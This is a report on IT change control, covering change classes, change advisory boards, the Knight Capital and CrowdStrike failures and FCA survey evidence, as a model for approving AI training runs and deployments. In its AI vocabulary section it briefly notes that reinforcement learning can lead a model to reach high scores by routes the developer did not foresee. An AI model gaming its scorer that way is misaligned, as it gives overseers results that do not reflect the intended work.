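# IT Change Classes and Change Advisory Boards as a Model for Approving AI Training Runs

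## What change control is for, and the AI terms the comparison needs

Change control is the set of rules an organisation uses to decide who may alter its computer systems and with whose permission. IT departments that practise it sort proposed changes by risk. Staff make routine changes under permission given once, in advance. A named reviewer assesses ordinary changes, and a committee, usually a change advisory board, considers the most dangerous ones. An AI company faces a similar decision whenever it starts to train a model or prepares to release one, because someone has to approve each step. How far the IT practice can serve as a pattern for that decision depends on what the practice is for, which a stock-market accident illustrates.

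Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems flooded the market with unintended orders for 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published its findings in an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's account, but it is detailed enough to follow step by step.

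The system at fault was an order router, a program that splits a customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was about to launch a programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new router code to take part. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had left on its servers. Knight also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Once the old code was gone, setting the flag to "yes" was meant to start the new function instead.

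Power Peg used to count the shares it had traded and stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step earlier in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg, which the change had made dangerous.

Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code on its servers a few at a time, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to review the work, and none did. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders repeatedly because it no longer registered that the parent orders had been filled. The 212 customer orders resulted in 4 million trades in 154 stocks. From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails with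 the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

While the router was still trading, the technology team looked for the cause and removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders were still arriving with the flag set, so Power Peg started up on those servers too.

Finextra reported in *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown* that a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy and that Knight later merged with a rival, Getco. The $12 million penalty came from the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule, which requires brokers to keep controls on the systems they connect to exchanges.

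### Four terms from one bad week

The standard vocabulary comes from ITIL, originally the Information Technology Infrastructure Library, a body of guidance on running IT services that the British government began in the 1980s. Its glossary, ITIL (2011), defines a change as the addition, modification or removal of anything that could affect IT services. Knight's new router code was an addition, the new meaning of the flag was a modification, and the planned deletion of Power Peg was a removal. The 2005 edit was also a change, though an engineer might reasonably have disagreed because it touched a function that nobody used. Power Peg was still on live servers, where the right flag would start it, so the edit could affect the service, and it caused damage seven years later. The hurried removal of code on 1 August was a change as well, and IT departments keep a shorter approval path for emergencies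 of that kind.

A request for change is a formal proposal written before the change is made. ITIL's glossary notes that people often misuse the term to mean the change itself or the record of it. The distinction matters because a proposal can still be refused, and it gives a reviewer something to check against. If a request for the router update had listed eight servers by name, a second technician could have checked each one.

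Rollback means returning a system to the version that ran before a change; the older ITIL term is "back-out". At Knight, rollback made the problem worse. Taking the new code off the seven good servers restored the earlier software but not the earlier conditions, because customers of the new programme were now sending orders with the flag set to "yes", which had not happened before that morning. Rollback reverses only the changed component, and whatever surrounds that component may have changed too. It also could not undo the trades that Knight had already made.

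Segregation of duties is the rule that whoever makes a change cannot approve it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *SoD* (separation of duty) gives a broader version, that no user should have enough privileges to misuse the system alone. Its example is that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. A stricter form is the two-person rule, which requires two different people to act before an operation goes ahead.

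### Two reasons to ask for approval

The SEC judged that a written procedure requiring "a simple double-check" could have found the server Knight missed and averted the event. That is plausible, since a second technician could have seen the fault by comparing the eight machines. A reviewer who read only the new code would have missed it, because that code worked. The check had to cover the deployment, because approving the design would not have caught the fault.

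Approval is also meant to stop one person from acting alone. DORA, a research programme on how organisations deliver software, explains segregation of duties as a way to ensure that no individual controls a process from end to end. For example, a programmer might deliberately add a line that rounds fractions of a cent into his own account, and reminding him to be careful would not prevent it. The Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a policy for the state's computer systems, gives both reasons for involving a second person: it reduces errors, and it means a would-be fraudster has to find an accomplice.

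A reviewer can both catch mistakes and prevent one person from making a change alone, but some checks do only one of these. An automated test that runs before every release may catch more mistakes than a tired colleague would, but it doesn't restrain anyone who can edit the test. A programmer who rereads her own work the next morning will also catch some errors, but rereading doesn't limit what she can do. A finance manager who cannot read code will catch few bugs, but if every change needs his password to go live, the programmer can no longer release one without his knowledge. Two colleagues who want the same forbidden change can satisfy a two-person rule and still make the change.

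Nobody at Knight was trying to get away with anything, so the case is evidence about mistakes and has no bearing on whether approvals restrain people who act deliberately. Anyone who wants to apply change control to AI companies needs to say whether it is meant to catch mistakes or to restrain deliberate misconduct, because a scheme that does the first well may do nothing for the second.

### Where the practice comes from

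IBM wrote down rules for changing systems before ITIL existed. According to Powell (2007), in *IBM Service Management*, a white paper from the company's services business, the rules came from practices that IBM developed in its own commercial data centres in the 1970s and published in a set of "yellow books", which covered configuration, change and release management, among other subjects. Powell says these books were a key input to the first version of ITIL, which the British government's Central Computer and Telecommunications Agency assembled in the late 1980s to standardise how departments ran their IT. He was selling IBM's consulting and had reason to exaggerate the company's role, but the order of events is not in much doubt. PeopleCert, a private company, now owns ITIL and announced a fifth version in January 2026.

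ITIL's own statements of purpose are almost entirely about the first reason for approval, and neither of the two below mentions fraud. In the 2011 glossary, the aim of change management is to allow beneficial changes with as little disruption as possible. In the fourth edition, as quoted in AWS's *Change enablement in ITIL®4*, the aim is to maximise the number of successful changes by assessing risks, authorising changes and managing the schedule.

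Much of the pressure on the other side came from accounting law. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires the management of listed companies to report each year on whether their internal controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. The Act doesn't prescribe a procedure for changing software, but companies use programs to produce their financial figures, so anyone who can quietly alter the programs can alter the figures. Auditors therefore sample past changes and check who requested each one, who approved it, and whether the same person also put it live. As a result, compliance managers typically want evidence that someone with the proper authority approved every change, according to DORA.

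Evidence of approval does not show that a check works, and Knight is an example of this too. The market access rule required the chief executive to certify every year that the firm's controls complied with it. In March 2012 he signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found that this was a drafting error that he did not notice. Eight senior employees had already signed a report to him with a similar error. Nine people had therefore signed defective wording five months before the accident, and the controls in question did not cover the deployment of code to the router. Knight's reviewers had mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without asking what the router might do if it went wrong.

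### The AI vocabulary

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in response to what a user types. Such a model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and software that does arithmetic on them. A training run is a computing job that sets or adjusts the weights, and there are several kinds.

In pretraining, the developer starts from more or less random weights and runs an enormous quantity of text through the model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The training software compares these predictions with the text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word or fragment more likely. If the text reads "the capital of France is Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 10 per cent, the adjustment raises that figure. Billions of such adjustments produce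 a model that has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning.

Fine-tuning continues training from existing weights on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a scorer rates each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The scorer may be a program that checks whether code runs, a person, or another model. Many engineers call reinforcement learning on a pretrained model a form of fine-tuning. Unlike fine-tuning on examples, though, reinforcement learning leaves the model to find its own way to a high score, sometimes by a route the developer did not foresee.

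A small firm carries out a training run when it downloads a published model and adjusts its weights on a few thousand customer-service transcripts, however little this costs. Rewriting the standing instructions that a model receives before every conversation is not a training run, even at a large developer, because the weights stay the same. An IT department would still count the rewritten instructions as a change, since they could affect a service that people are using.

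A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved during a training run. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work to a hardware failure, and so that they can return to an earlier one if training goes wrong. Each checkpoint is also a working model that someone with access can load and use while the run is still going.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. It can be a set of programming problems with known answers, or a determined attempt to get the model to help with something dangerous. Running an evaluation does not change the model's weights. Developers can evaluate a checkpoint in the middle of a training run.

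Deployment means putting a model to use. External deployment gives access to people outside the developer, from a single customer to the general public. Internal deployment is use by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. An engineer who gives a checkpoint test questions and records the answers is evaluating it. If she then lets the same checkpoint write code for the company's products, that is internal deployment, even though no one outside the company has used the model and there has been no launch to approve.

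The last term measures size. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. The total number of FLOP used in training is the usual measure of a run's compute, and the sum is simple:

total FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × seconds of running time

Suppose 10,000 chips each sustain 10^15 FLOP per second for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. The run uses 10^4 × 10^15 × 8.64 × 10^6, or about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which measures the speed of a machine rather than the size of a job.) A developer can calculate this total before the run starts, from the number of chips it has booked and for how long, but cannot tell from it what the model will learn.

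Before making a change, an IT department knows which servers it will affect, whether staff have made the same change many times before, and how to reverse it. The department can therefore approve some changes with little review and send others to a committee. Could an AI company sort its training runs and releases in the same way, by the compute they use, what the resulting model can do, or who gets access to it? If so, would the resulting decisions bind the company's leaders as well as its technicians?

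## How IT departments sort changes into standard, normal, major and emergency

ITIL has three classes of change, which are standard, normal and emergency. AXELOS's *Glossary* (2020), the official vocabulary of ITIL 4, defines a standard change as a low-risk, pre-authorised change that staff understand well, have fully documented and can make without further approval. It defines an emergency change as one that the organisation must introduce as soon as possible. The glossary has no entry for a normal change. IT Process Maps' *Change Management* gives the usual definition, which is any change that is neither standard nor emergency.

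Normal is therefore the default class. A change that nobody at the firm has made before is normal even if it looks harmless, because nobody has approved it in advance. ITIL v5 Compass' *Change Enablement*, an unofficial summary of the newest edition, lists the risk of a normal change as unknown, medium or high, so a department that cannot tell how risky a change is has to treat it as normal.

The emergency class depends on urgency, while the others depend on risk. A fix that two tired engineers write overnight for a failing payment system may well be riskier than any upgrade the firm planned that year, yet fewer people will review it beforehand.

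In ITIL, major changes are a grade of normal change. According to IT Process Maps, many organisations grade normal changes as minor, significant or major. The change manager, who runs the process day to day, might approve a significant change alone, while a major one goes to the change advisory board (CAB). Other firms treat major as a separate class, and some writers attribute this to ITIL. Celonis' *What is ITIL change management and how should you approach it?*, for instance, lists four ITIL types. The label matters little as long as the firm has settled who approves such changes. ITIL calls whoever approves a given class of change the change authority.

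ITIL's fifth edition has kept the scheme so far. Its definition of change enablement, ITIL's current name for change management, matches the fourth edition's word for word, judging by ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained*. Roman Jouravlev, one of ITIL's architects, wrote in ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained* that the fourth edition's detailed guides did not change at launch. PeopleCert planned to update them in the second half of 2026, mainly to align the terminology.

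### One patch on each path

Suppose a database engineer at a state agency wants to install a patch from the database's supplier. The next steps depend on the change's class, and the version of ServiceNow's *Change Management Process Guide* (2022) that Washington State publishes lists them. ServiceNow sells software that IT departments use to file and approve changes.

If nobody has approved this sort of patch in advance, it is a normal change. The engineer opens a record, which stays a private draft until she requests approval. She must fill in eighteen fields before the software will accept the request. Many of them, such as the affected service and the planned start and end, only identify the change. The ones that take work are the justification, the implementation plan, the test plan, the communication plan, the analysis of risk and impact, and the backout plan for reversing the change.

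The service owner, who is accountable for the service that the database supports, reads the request first and can send it back with a written reason. The CAB then approves it and confirms the date. On the night, the engineer starts the change in the software, which records the time, and then installs the patch. Afterwards she marks the change as successful, successful with issues, or unsuccessful. If she chooses either of the last two, the change managers may look more closely at what went wrong. They can also reopen a closed record if problems appear later.

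The engineer rates her own work, and a good rating can spare her a review. Her rating matters again when someone proposes making the patch a standard change.

If attackers are already using the flaw that the patch repairs, the change is an emergency, and the service owner alone approves it on behalf of everyone who would normally have a say. If even that would take too long, the engineer installs the patch first and files the record afterwards, with dates in the past. ServiceNow recommends that the change managers then check why the patch could not wait for approval. ITIL calls a check after the event a post-implementation review, and in an emergency this review has to cover much of what assessment covers in the normal process.

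Organisations disagree about who should approve emergency changes. Under the general settings documented in ServiceNow's *Change types* (2025), an emergency change skips peer review and goes straight to the CAB's approval group. IT Process Maps describes an emergency board made up of a few CAB members whom the change manager can reach at short notice.

If the agency installs this patch every month, it may have a pre-approved template with the repeatable details already filled in. The engineer then picks the template from a catalogue and needs no approval from her colleagues or the board.

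Replacing the database with another product would be a major change. Washington's process has no separate path for major changes, since every normal change goes to a CAB anyway. IT Process Maps describes a fuller process, in which the sponsor of a major change submits a proposal before anyone starts on the design. The CAB, with senior IT management if necessary, then authorises the planning. The change manager and the CAB later decide whether to build the new system and, once staff have built and tested it, whether to deploy it. The sponsor therefore has to ask for permission several times, and the reviewers know more each time.

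### Putting a number on risk

The Washington guide gives the requester six questions for rating a change: how complex it is, whether the department has made this type of change successfully before, how many users it will affect, how many groups have to take part, how long it will take to make, and how long it would take to reverse.

She then rates the risk herself. Low means the change is proven and repeatable. Medium means the department has little or no experience with the change, and high means it is complex or difficult, but in both cases she expects it to succeed. A separate field records the impact, which is whether the service will stay available, run in a degraded state or stop.

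Some departments put numbers on the two judgments and multiply them:

risk score = likelihood of failure (1 to 5) × impact of failure (1 to 5)

A hypothetical bank considers changes scoring 1 to 4 for the standard class, treats those scoring 5 to 14 as normal, and sends those scoring 15 or more to its board as major. The cut-offs and the scores below are invented to show how the six questions help determine a change's class. The third change, a core banking migration, moves every customer's account and its history to a new central ledger.

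| Change | Done before? | If it fails | Reversing it | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding storage to a file server | Hundreds of times | One team's files open slowly | Minutes | 1 × 2 = 2 | Standard, if a template exists |
| Upgrading a database | Twice, on smaller systems | 400 staff lose a system for a morning | Two hours, from a backup | 3 × 3 = 9 | Normal |
| Core banking migration | Never | Customers cannot see or move their money | Impractical after the first day's transactions | 4 × 5 = 20 | Major |

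The first number depends on how new and complex the change is. The second depends on how many people a failure would affect and for how long, which depends partly on how long a rollback takes.

Multiplying likelihood by impact can give very different risks the same score. A change that almost never fails but would stop the whole bank scores 1 × 5 = 5, and so does a change that nearly always goes wrong but annoys only one person (5 × 1 = 5). The bank should not treat the two alike. The scores are ranks, so they don't show how much worse one level is than the next, and the step from impact 4 to impact 5 might be the difference between a bad day and insolvency. A sensible fix is a separate rule that no change with an impact of 5 can be standard, however unlikely it is to fail.

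### The same scheme at two universities

Universities publish their policies, so readers can compare how two of them apply the classes. *Change Enablement*, the policy of Metro State in Minnesota, was last modified in July 2026 and closely follows the fourth edition of ITIL. It uses the three ITIL classes and assigns each change a change authority based on its type and possible impact. The CAB may give expert advice on high-impact changes, but the policy favours decentralised authorisation, such as review by a colleague or an automated test.

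UNC-Chapel Hill's *ITS Unit Standard on IT Change Management*, which covers the university's central IT staff, has four classes of change: operational, standard, normal and emergency. Operational, the lowest class, is day-to-day work that harms no customer or service and needs no outage. The CAB must ensure that staff document all other changes. It reviews normal changes, audits standard changes and checks for segregation of duties, to the extent that this is "necessary and possible", which is a more active role than the CAB has at Metro State. A senior executive must endorse an emergency change.

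The operational class makes sense for resetting a printer, but under UNC's definitions Knight Capital's engineers could also, in good faith, have called their 2005 edit to the router operational and left no record of it. Metro State aims to record every change, so someone investigating later would at least have had an entry to find there. An operational change is one that does no harm, so nobody can be certain that a change belongs in that class until after it is made, when it is too late to file a request.

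### Earning the standard class and losing it

A normal change becomes standard when the department decides it no longer needs to consider each instance. In practice, the change must have been made repeatedly without problems, and it needs a written procedure that anyone on the team could follow and someone to keep that procedure up to date. Under Washington's process, staff can propose a template based on any earlier change that nobody marked as unsuccessful, and the change managers decide whether it qualifies. One successful change is enough for a proposal, though ServiceNow's definition requires a "proven history of success".

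How much history is enough? If a change fails with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that would still produce such a run at least one time in twenty is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Twenty runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1 per cent. A team that does a storage upgrade every week would need about six years to reach 300. Most departments rightly rely on their understanding of the job as well as its record, but a record of twenty runs is weaker evidence about rare failures than it seems.

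A change can also leave the standard class. BMC, which sells IT management software, explains that a standard change needs a full risk assessment when the department creates it, and again when the department modifies it because the business has changed or an incident has occurred. A change in the business is easier to overlook than an incident, particularly if the people who know about it don't use the template. For example, a bank might buy a new model of disk array while its technicians keep following the storage procedure for the old one. The template would still be in the catalogue with an excellent record, but that record would come from different equipment. UNC's audits of standard changes give the CAB a chance to catch this before it causes an incident.

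### CrowdStrike's routine update

CrowdStrike sells security software to companies. Its sensor, a program on each protected computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of sensor update. New code went through automated and manual tests, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, content updates, contained configuration data describing suspicious behaviour for the sensor to look for. CrowdStrike validated these automatically and released them without a staged rollout. It sent out 10 to 12 a day, according to TechRadar's *Perfect storm*.

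CrowdStrike handled content updates the way an IT department handles standard changes, though it did not call them that. The updates were frequent and followed a fixed procedure, and an automated check replaced a fresh decision on each one.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a sensor release in February 2024. The release included a new template for detecting attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel Windows programs use to pass messages to one another. The template's definition listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm at first because the test cases and early content updates had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the twenty-first position, so the sensor never had to read the missing value.

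At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more updates based on the template, and one of them had a specific pattern in the twenty-first position. The program that validated updates was written on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. On customers' machines, the sensor read past the end of its list of values, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Airlines had grounded flights and hospitals had cancelled surgery. In *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a September hearing, Representative Eric Swalwell put the number of crashed devices at 8.5 million and cited an insurer's estimate of $5.4 billion in losses. Withdrawing the file protected machines that connected later, but it did not revive those that had crashed and could not restart properly. CrowdStrike did not count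 about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors online again until 29 July. Someone asked beforehand how long the update would take to reverse would probably have estimated minutes.

CrowdStrike released the update because of the testing in March, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier updates from the same template. Any IT department would put a change in the standard class for the same reasons. But there had been only four earlier updates, and by the formula above, four updates without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 53 per cent. CrowdStrike could fairly reply that it had released thousands of content updates of other kinds without such a disaster, but the update of 19 July was the first from this template to use the twenty-first value, so none of the earlier updates had tested that use. Past successes justify putting a new change in the standard class only if it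 is the same kind of change as the earlier ones.

Concentrating on the likelihood of failure was also a mistake. Suppose one content update in 20,000 causes an outage like this. At eleven updates a day, that means one outage about every five years. With losses of $5.4 billion per outage, the expected cost of each update is $270,000. Under the bank's scoring scheme, an update would score 1 × 5 = 5, one point above the range for standard changes. An update that could cause billions of dollars in losses does not belong in a low-risk class unless something limits the damage.

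Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike executive who testified, was too generous in calling the causes a "perfect storm". Several faults did have to coincide, but a staged release would have contained the damage whichever of them was present, and CrowdStrike already released its code in stages. Swalwell pointed out that another security firm, Symantec, had begun releasing updates in increments after a faulty one crashed its customers' machines in 2007.

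CrowdStrike corrected the count of input values, added checks to the sensor and the validator, and began testing each update individually. It also decided to release every content update first to a small group of machines and then to successively larger ones, pausing at each stage to look for trouble. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reported that the company was reviewing updates more intensively but still releasing 10 to 12 a day. CrowdStrike did not send each update to a committee, which seems the right choice, because a board reviewing that many updates a day would probably not have counted the input values. Releasing the faulty update to 1 per cent of the affected machines first would have crashed about 85,000 computers and revealed the fault without anyone having predicted it.

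The update also changed the customers' own systems, and their change managers had no chance to assess it. A hospital could delay new sensor code, but content updates arrived automatically. CrowdStrike has since let customers choose whether to receive content updates early or later, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024).

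### Reasons to choose the wrong class

CrowdStrike's staff seem to have believed that the update was routine. Elsewhere, people have a reason to call a change routine even if they don't believe it is, because routine changes take less work to submit. In Washington's process, the person who wants a change also rates its risk. She has to fill in eighteen fields and get two approvals for a normal change, but only has to fill in a template for a standard one.

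An engineer can get a change into a class with less review without lying. Suppose the agency has a template for monthly database patches, and this month's patch also alters how the database sorts names. The patch still fits the template if nobody reads it strictly. She can do the same with risk scores. If she gives a change a likelihood of 3 and an impact of 4, it scores 12 and counts as normal. A likelihood of 4 would have made the score 16 and sent the change to the board, but nobody could prove that the 3 was dishonest.

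Splitting a large change is harder to judge because it is often good practice. IT Process Maps recommends breaking bigger changes into smaller ones that carry less risk. A bank might move its staff's own accounts to the new ledger first, then one branch, then a region, and stop at any point with both ledgers working. Each step is less risky than the full migration. But the bank could also file forty requests with names like "copy customer table" and "redirect payment feed", each scoring 4, that do nothing useful until the last one switches the whole bank over. Together they carry the risk of the original migration, but no reviewer sees a score of 20. To tell the two kinds of split apart, reviewers need to check whether the bank could stop after any piece and still have a working service. They can do that only if they see the pieces together, which they won't if each request goes to whoever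 is on duty.

Declaring an emergency is the most direct way to avoid the full process, since it removes reviewers and can postpone the paperwork until after the change. Some emergencies are caused by the requester. For example, a security certificate, the digital credential that lets browsers trust a website, has an expiry date that the department knows in advance. If the team forgets about it until the evening before, the website will fail in the morning unless the certificate is replaced. The replacement is still an emergency change, because the definition depends on how soon the change must happen, not on why nobody made it earlier. Refusing the request would only harm the website's users.

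To catch misuse of the emergency class, managers have to look at the pattern of changes instead of single cases. Metro State counts a high percentage of emergency changes as a sign of poor planning, and ITIL v5 Compass suggests keeping the share below 5 per cent. A department that makes 200 changes a month and files 30 of them as emergencies is at 15 per cent, and its manager should find out which teams they come from. The target also gives a team near the limit a reason to misfile, and it may label real emergencies as normal changes and wait for approval while a service is down. These rules suggest that managers expect some abuse, but they don't show how common it is.

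UNC requires an executive to endorse each emergency change. An engineer who has merely missed the deadline for the next board meeting will hesitate to ask a vice chancellor to sign. But the rule does little to restrain an executive who wants the change made tonight, and the chief information officer, who can endorse emergency changes, can also grant written exceptions to the whole standard.

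## How change advisory boards work, and whether they prevent failures

The change manager usually runs the change advisory board. Its regular members come from the teams that look after servers, networks and databases and from the departments that depend on those systems. Other people attend only when a request concerns them. For example, someone from accounts attends when the payroll program is being changed, because the engineers may not know which day staff are paid. Some firms also invite suppliers or customers.

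Before each meeting, the change manager sends the board a list of requested changes. The members ask what each change is for, what it could break, whether anyone has tested it and how staff would reverse it. They then agree on a date or send the request back. A careful board also reviews the changes made since the last meeting, especially any that went wrong.

The agreed dates go into a change schedule, a calendar of planned changes. Suppose the network team wants to replace a switch at ten on Saturday night, and the payroll team plans to copy its database to a new server at the same time. A colleague who reviewed either request alone would approve it, but replacing the switch could interrupt the copy and leave the new server with an incomplete database. The board sees both requests, so it can move one to Sunday.

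When a few members decide on emergency changes for the whole board, the firm needs to settle in advance who they are and what they may authorise. Otherwise an engineer in a hurry can call whichever member is most likely to agree.

Real meetings are often less thorough than this. In *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, Yates describes members working through a long list that has built up over a week, though each item matters to only one or two people in the room. They ask only whether the change will cause downtime and whether there is a rollback plan. Yates is a consultant writing for a company that sells deployment software, and he gives no data, but his account is believable because a board that gets through 40 requests in an hour has 90 seconds for each.

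### Advising and approving

In ITIL, the change advisory board gives advice and the change authority decides, but many firms will not make a major change without the board's consent. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, describes both arrangements in one glossary. It defines the board as a body that supports the authorisation of changes, and a major change as one that usually requires approval from management and the board.

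Whether the board advises or approves matters when it objects. The change manager can overrule a board that only advises, but she will have to explain herself if the change fails. If the board has to approve, the change stops, but no one person answers for the decision because a dozen people made it.

A firm's written policy doesn't always settle whether its board advises or decides. A change manager who has never overruled her board has in effect let it decide. If a chief executive announces a new service's launch date a week before the board sees the request, the members will find it very hard to refuse, even if the rules require their approval.

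### The cost of waiting for a meeting

A board that meets on a fixed day delays every request, including the ones it approves without discussion. Suppose it meets on Thursdays at ten and wants the papers two days before. A request that arrives just before the deadline on Tuesday waits two days. One that arrives just after the deadline misses that meeting and waits nine. If requests arrive evenly through the week, then

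average wait = notice period + (time between meetings ÷ 2) = 2 + 7/2 = 5.5 days

Meeting more often doesn't remove the notice period. If a board met every day but still required papers two days ahead, requests would wait two and a half days on average. Each time the weekly board sends a request back, perhaps because a form is incomplete, it adds seven days to the wait. If that happens to one request in ten, the average wait rises to 6.2 days. Staff may then have to wait for a quiet period, such as Saturday night, to make an approved change.

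The wait is the same no matter how small the change is. Five and a half days is a minor nuisance for a project that took three months, but it is 132 times as long as the work on a fix that took an hour.

Engineers keep working while they wait for approval, so finished changes accumulate and often go live together. A team might finish 25 changes a week, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of containing a serious fault. It could release each change as soon as it is ready or release all 25 after the board's weekly meeting.

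| | Released one at a time | Released together |
|---|---|---|
| Releases per week | 25 | 1 |
| Expected faulty changes per week | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a given release contains a fault | 2% | 1 − 0.98^25 = 40% |
| New changes to examine after a failure | 1 | 25 |
| Sound changes that a rollback also removes | None | Up to 24 |

Batching makes the faults in this example harder to find and reverse, so an outage is likely to last longer. Although it creates no faults here, it can in practice, because each engineer may have tested her change against a version of the system without her colleagues' changes.

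The table also shows a problem with comparing failure rates between firms. The failure rate per release is 2 per cent in one column and 40 per cent in the other, although the code is the same. A firm that makes small releases will look safer on this measure even if its customers experience just as many faults.

The paperwork takes time too. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a manager at Morgan Stanley whose colleague documented that getting a single line of code into use took three tickets in the bank's task-tracking system, a change ticket, and 81 steps to create the paperwork and get it approved. The board wasn't responsible for all of this, and one co-author runs a company that sells an alternative. Even so, that much paperwork gives engineers a good reason to put several changes into one request.

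### A million changes at British financial firms

Critics of boards accept that the burden of boards would be justified if they prevented failures, but argue that they don't. Much of their evidence comes from an FCA review published in February 2021. The regulator asked 23 firms (eight wholesale, eight retail and seven insurers) for figures on the more than one million changes they had made to live systems in 2019.

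About 1.6 per cent of the changes caused an incident, meaning an unplanned interruption to a service or a fall in its quality. The firms classed nearly 68,000 changes as major, and these caused 2,600 incidents, a rate of 3.8 per cent. The FCA gives the total number of incidents as 13,767 in one place and nearly 20,000 in another, so the overall rate is only approximate. On either total, major changes were riskier than the rest, making up about 7 per cent of all changes but causing between 13 and 19 per cent of the incidents.

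Emergency changes caused a new incident 1.5 per cent of the time, which is surprisingly low for rushed work with less review. The FCA suggests that engineers often made these changes while an incident was already open, so a failed fix did not always count as a new one. Emergency changes usually made up 3 to 5 per cent of all changes, but almost 20 per cent in some firms. The FCA links high shares to old technology, but doesn't say how many of these changes were ordinary ones that staff classed as emergencies to avoid the queue.

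Change advisory boards were one of the main controls on major changes. They approved more than 90 per cent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. The FCA said this raised questions about whether boards provide real assurance, and suggested that many of them perform a "flight control" role instead. That role is still useful, because a board can keep two teams from making conflicting changes at the same time, much as an air traffic controller keeps two aircraft from using the same runway at once.

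The 3.8 per cent failure rate does not show that boards are ineffective, because firms send their riskiest changes to boards. Patients in intensive care likewise die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker. To measure the effect of boards, the FCA would have needed to compare major changes that a board reviewed with similar ones that no board reviewed, and it had no such unreviewed group. Boards may have halved a failure rate that would otherwise have been 7.6 per cent, or they may have had no effect.

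The approval rate settles just as little. Suppose a firm's staff propose 1,000 changes, of which 40 are bad, meaning that they will fail if they go ahead. The other 960 will work. Here are three boards that a firm might have:

| How the board chooses | Refused | Bad changes refused | Approved | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 100 at random | 100 | 4 | 900 | 36 | 4.0% |
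| Refuses 100, including half the bad ones | 100 | 20 | 900 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Refuses only bad ones, and finds half of them | 20 | 20 | 980 | 20 | 2.0% |

A board with a high approval rate may be very good or very bad. Two of the three boards approve 90 per cent of changes, but one refuses at random and is useless, while the other finds half the bad changes and nearly halves the failure rate. The third board, which is the best at telling bad changes from good ones, approves 98 per cent.

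The board in the middle row refuses 80 sound changes to stop 20 bad ones. That is worth doing only if a failure costs the firm more than four times as much as wrongly refusing a sound change. A failure in a bank's ledger could easily cost that much, but for a typing error on a help page, the board is a waste of everyone's time.

A change advisory board that has refused nothing for a year may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or engineers may be anticipating its questions and withdrawing or fixing weak proposals before the meeting. The record of decisions looks the same in both cases. A firm could find out which is happening by adding a few deliberately flawed proposals to the agenda and counting how many the board catches.

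Some of the FCA's findings support formal control. Firms that had kept the same arrangements for governing technology change for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer arrangements. Firms that used a wide range of technical and business knowledge to assess what a change might affect also did better, and a board is supposed to bring together people with that knowledge.

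But the evidence from longer-standing governance is weaker than it sounds. Firms tend to rewrite their rules after a serious failure, so new arrangements may be a sign of recent trouble. Most of the firms had used their arrangements for only six months to a year. With 23 firms, a few unlucky ones could also produce much of the pattern.

### What the surveys found

The best-known evidence against boards comes from surveys of people who write and run software. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. DevOps means that the people who write software and the people who run it work as one team, or close to it. Firms that required approval from outside the team, such as from a board, released changes less often and more slowly. Puppet Labs judged that outside approval had a negligible effect on stability.

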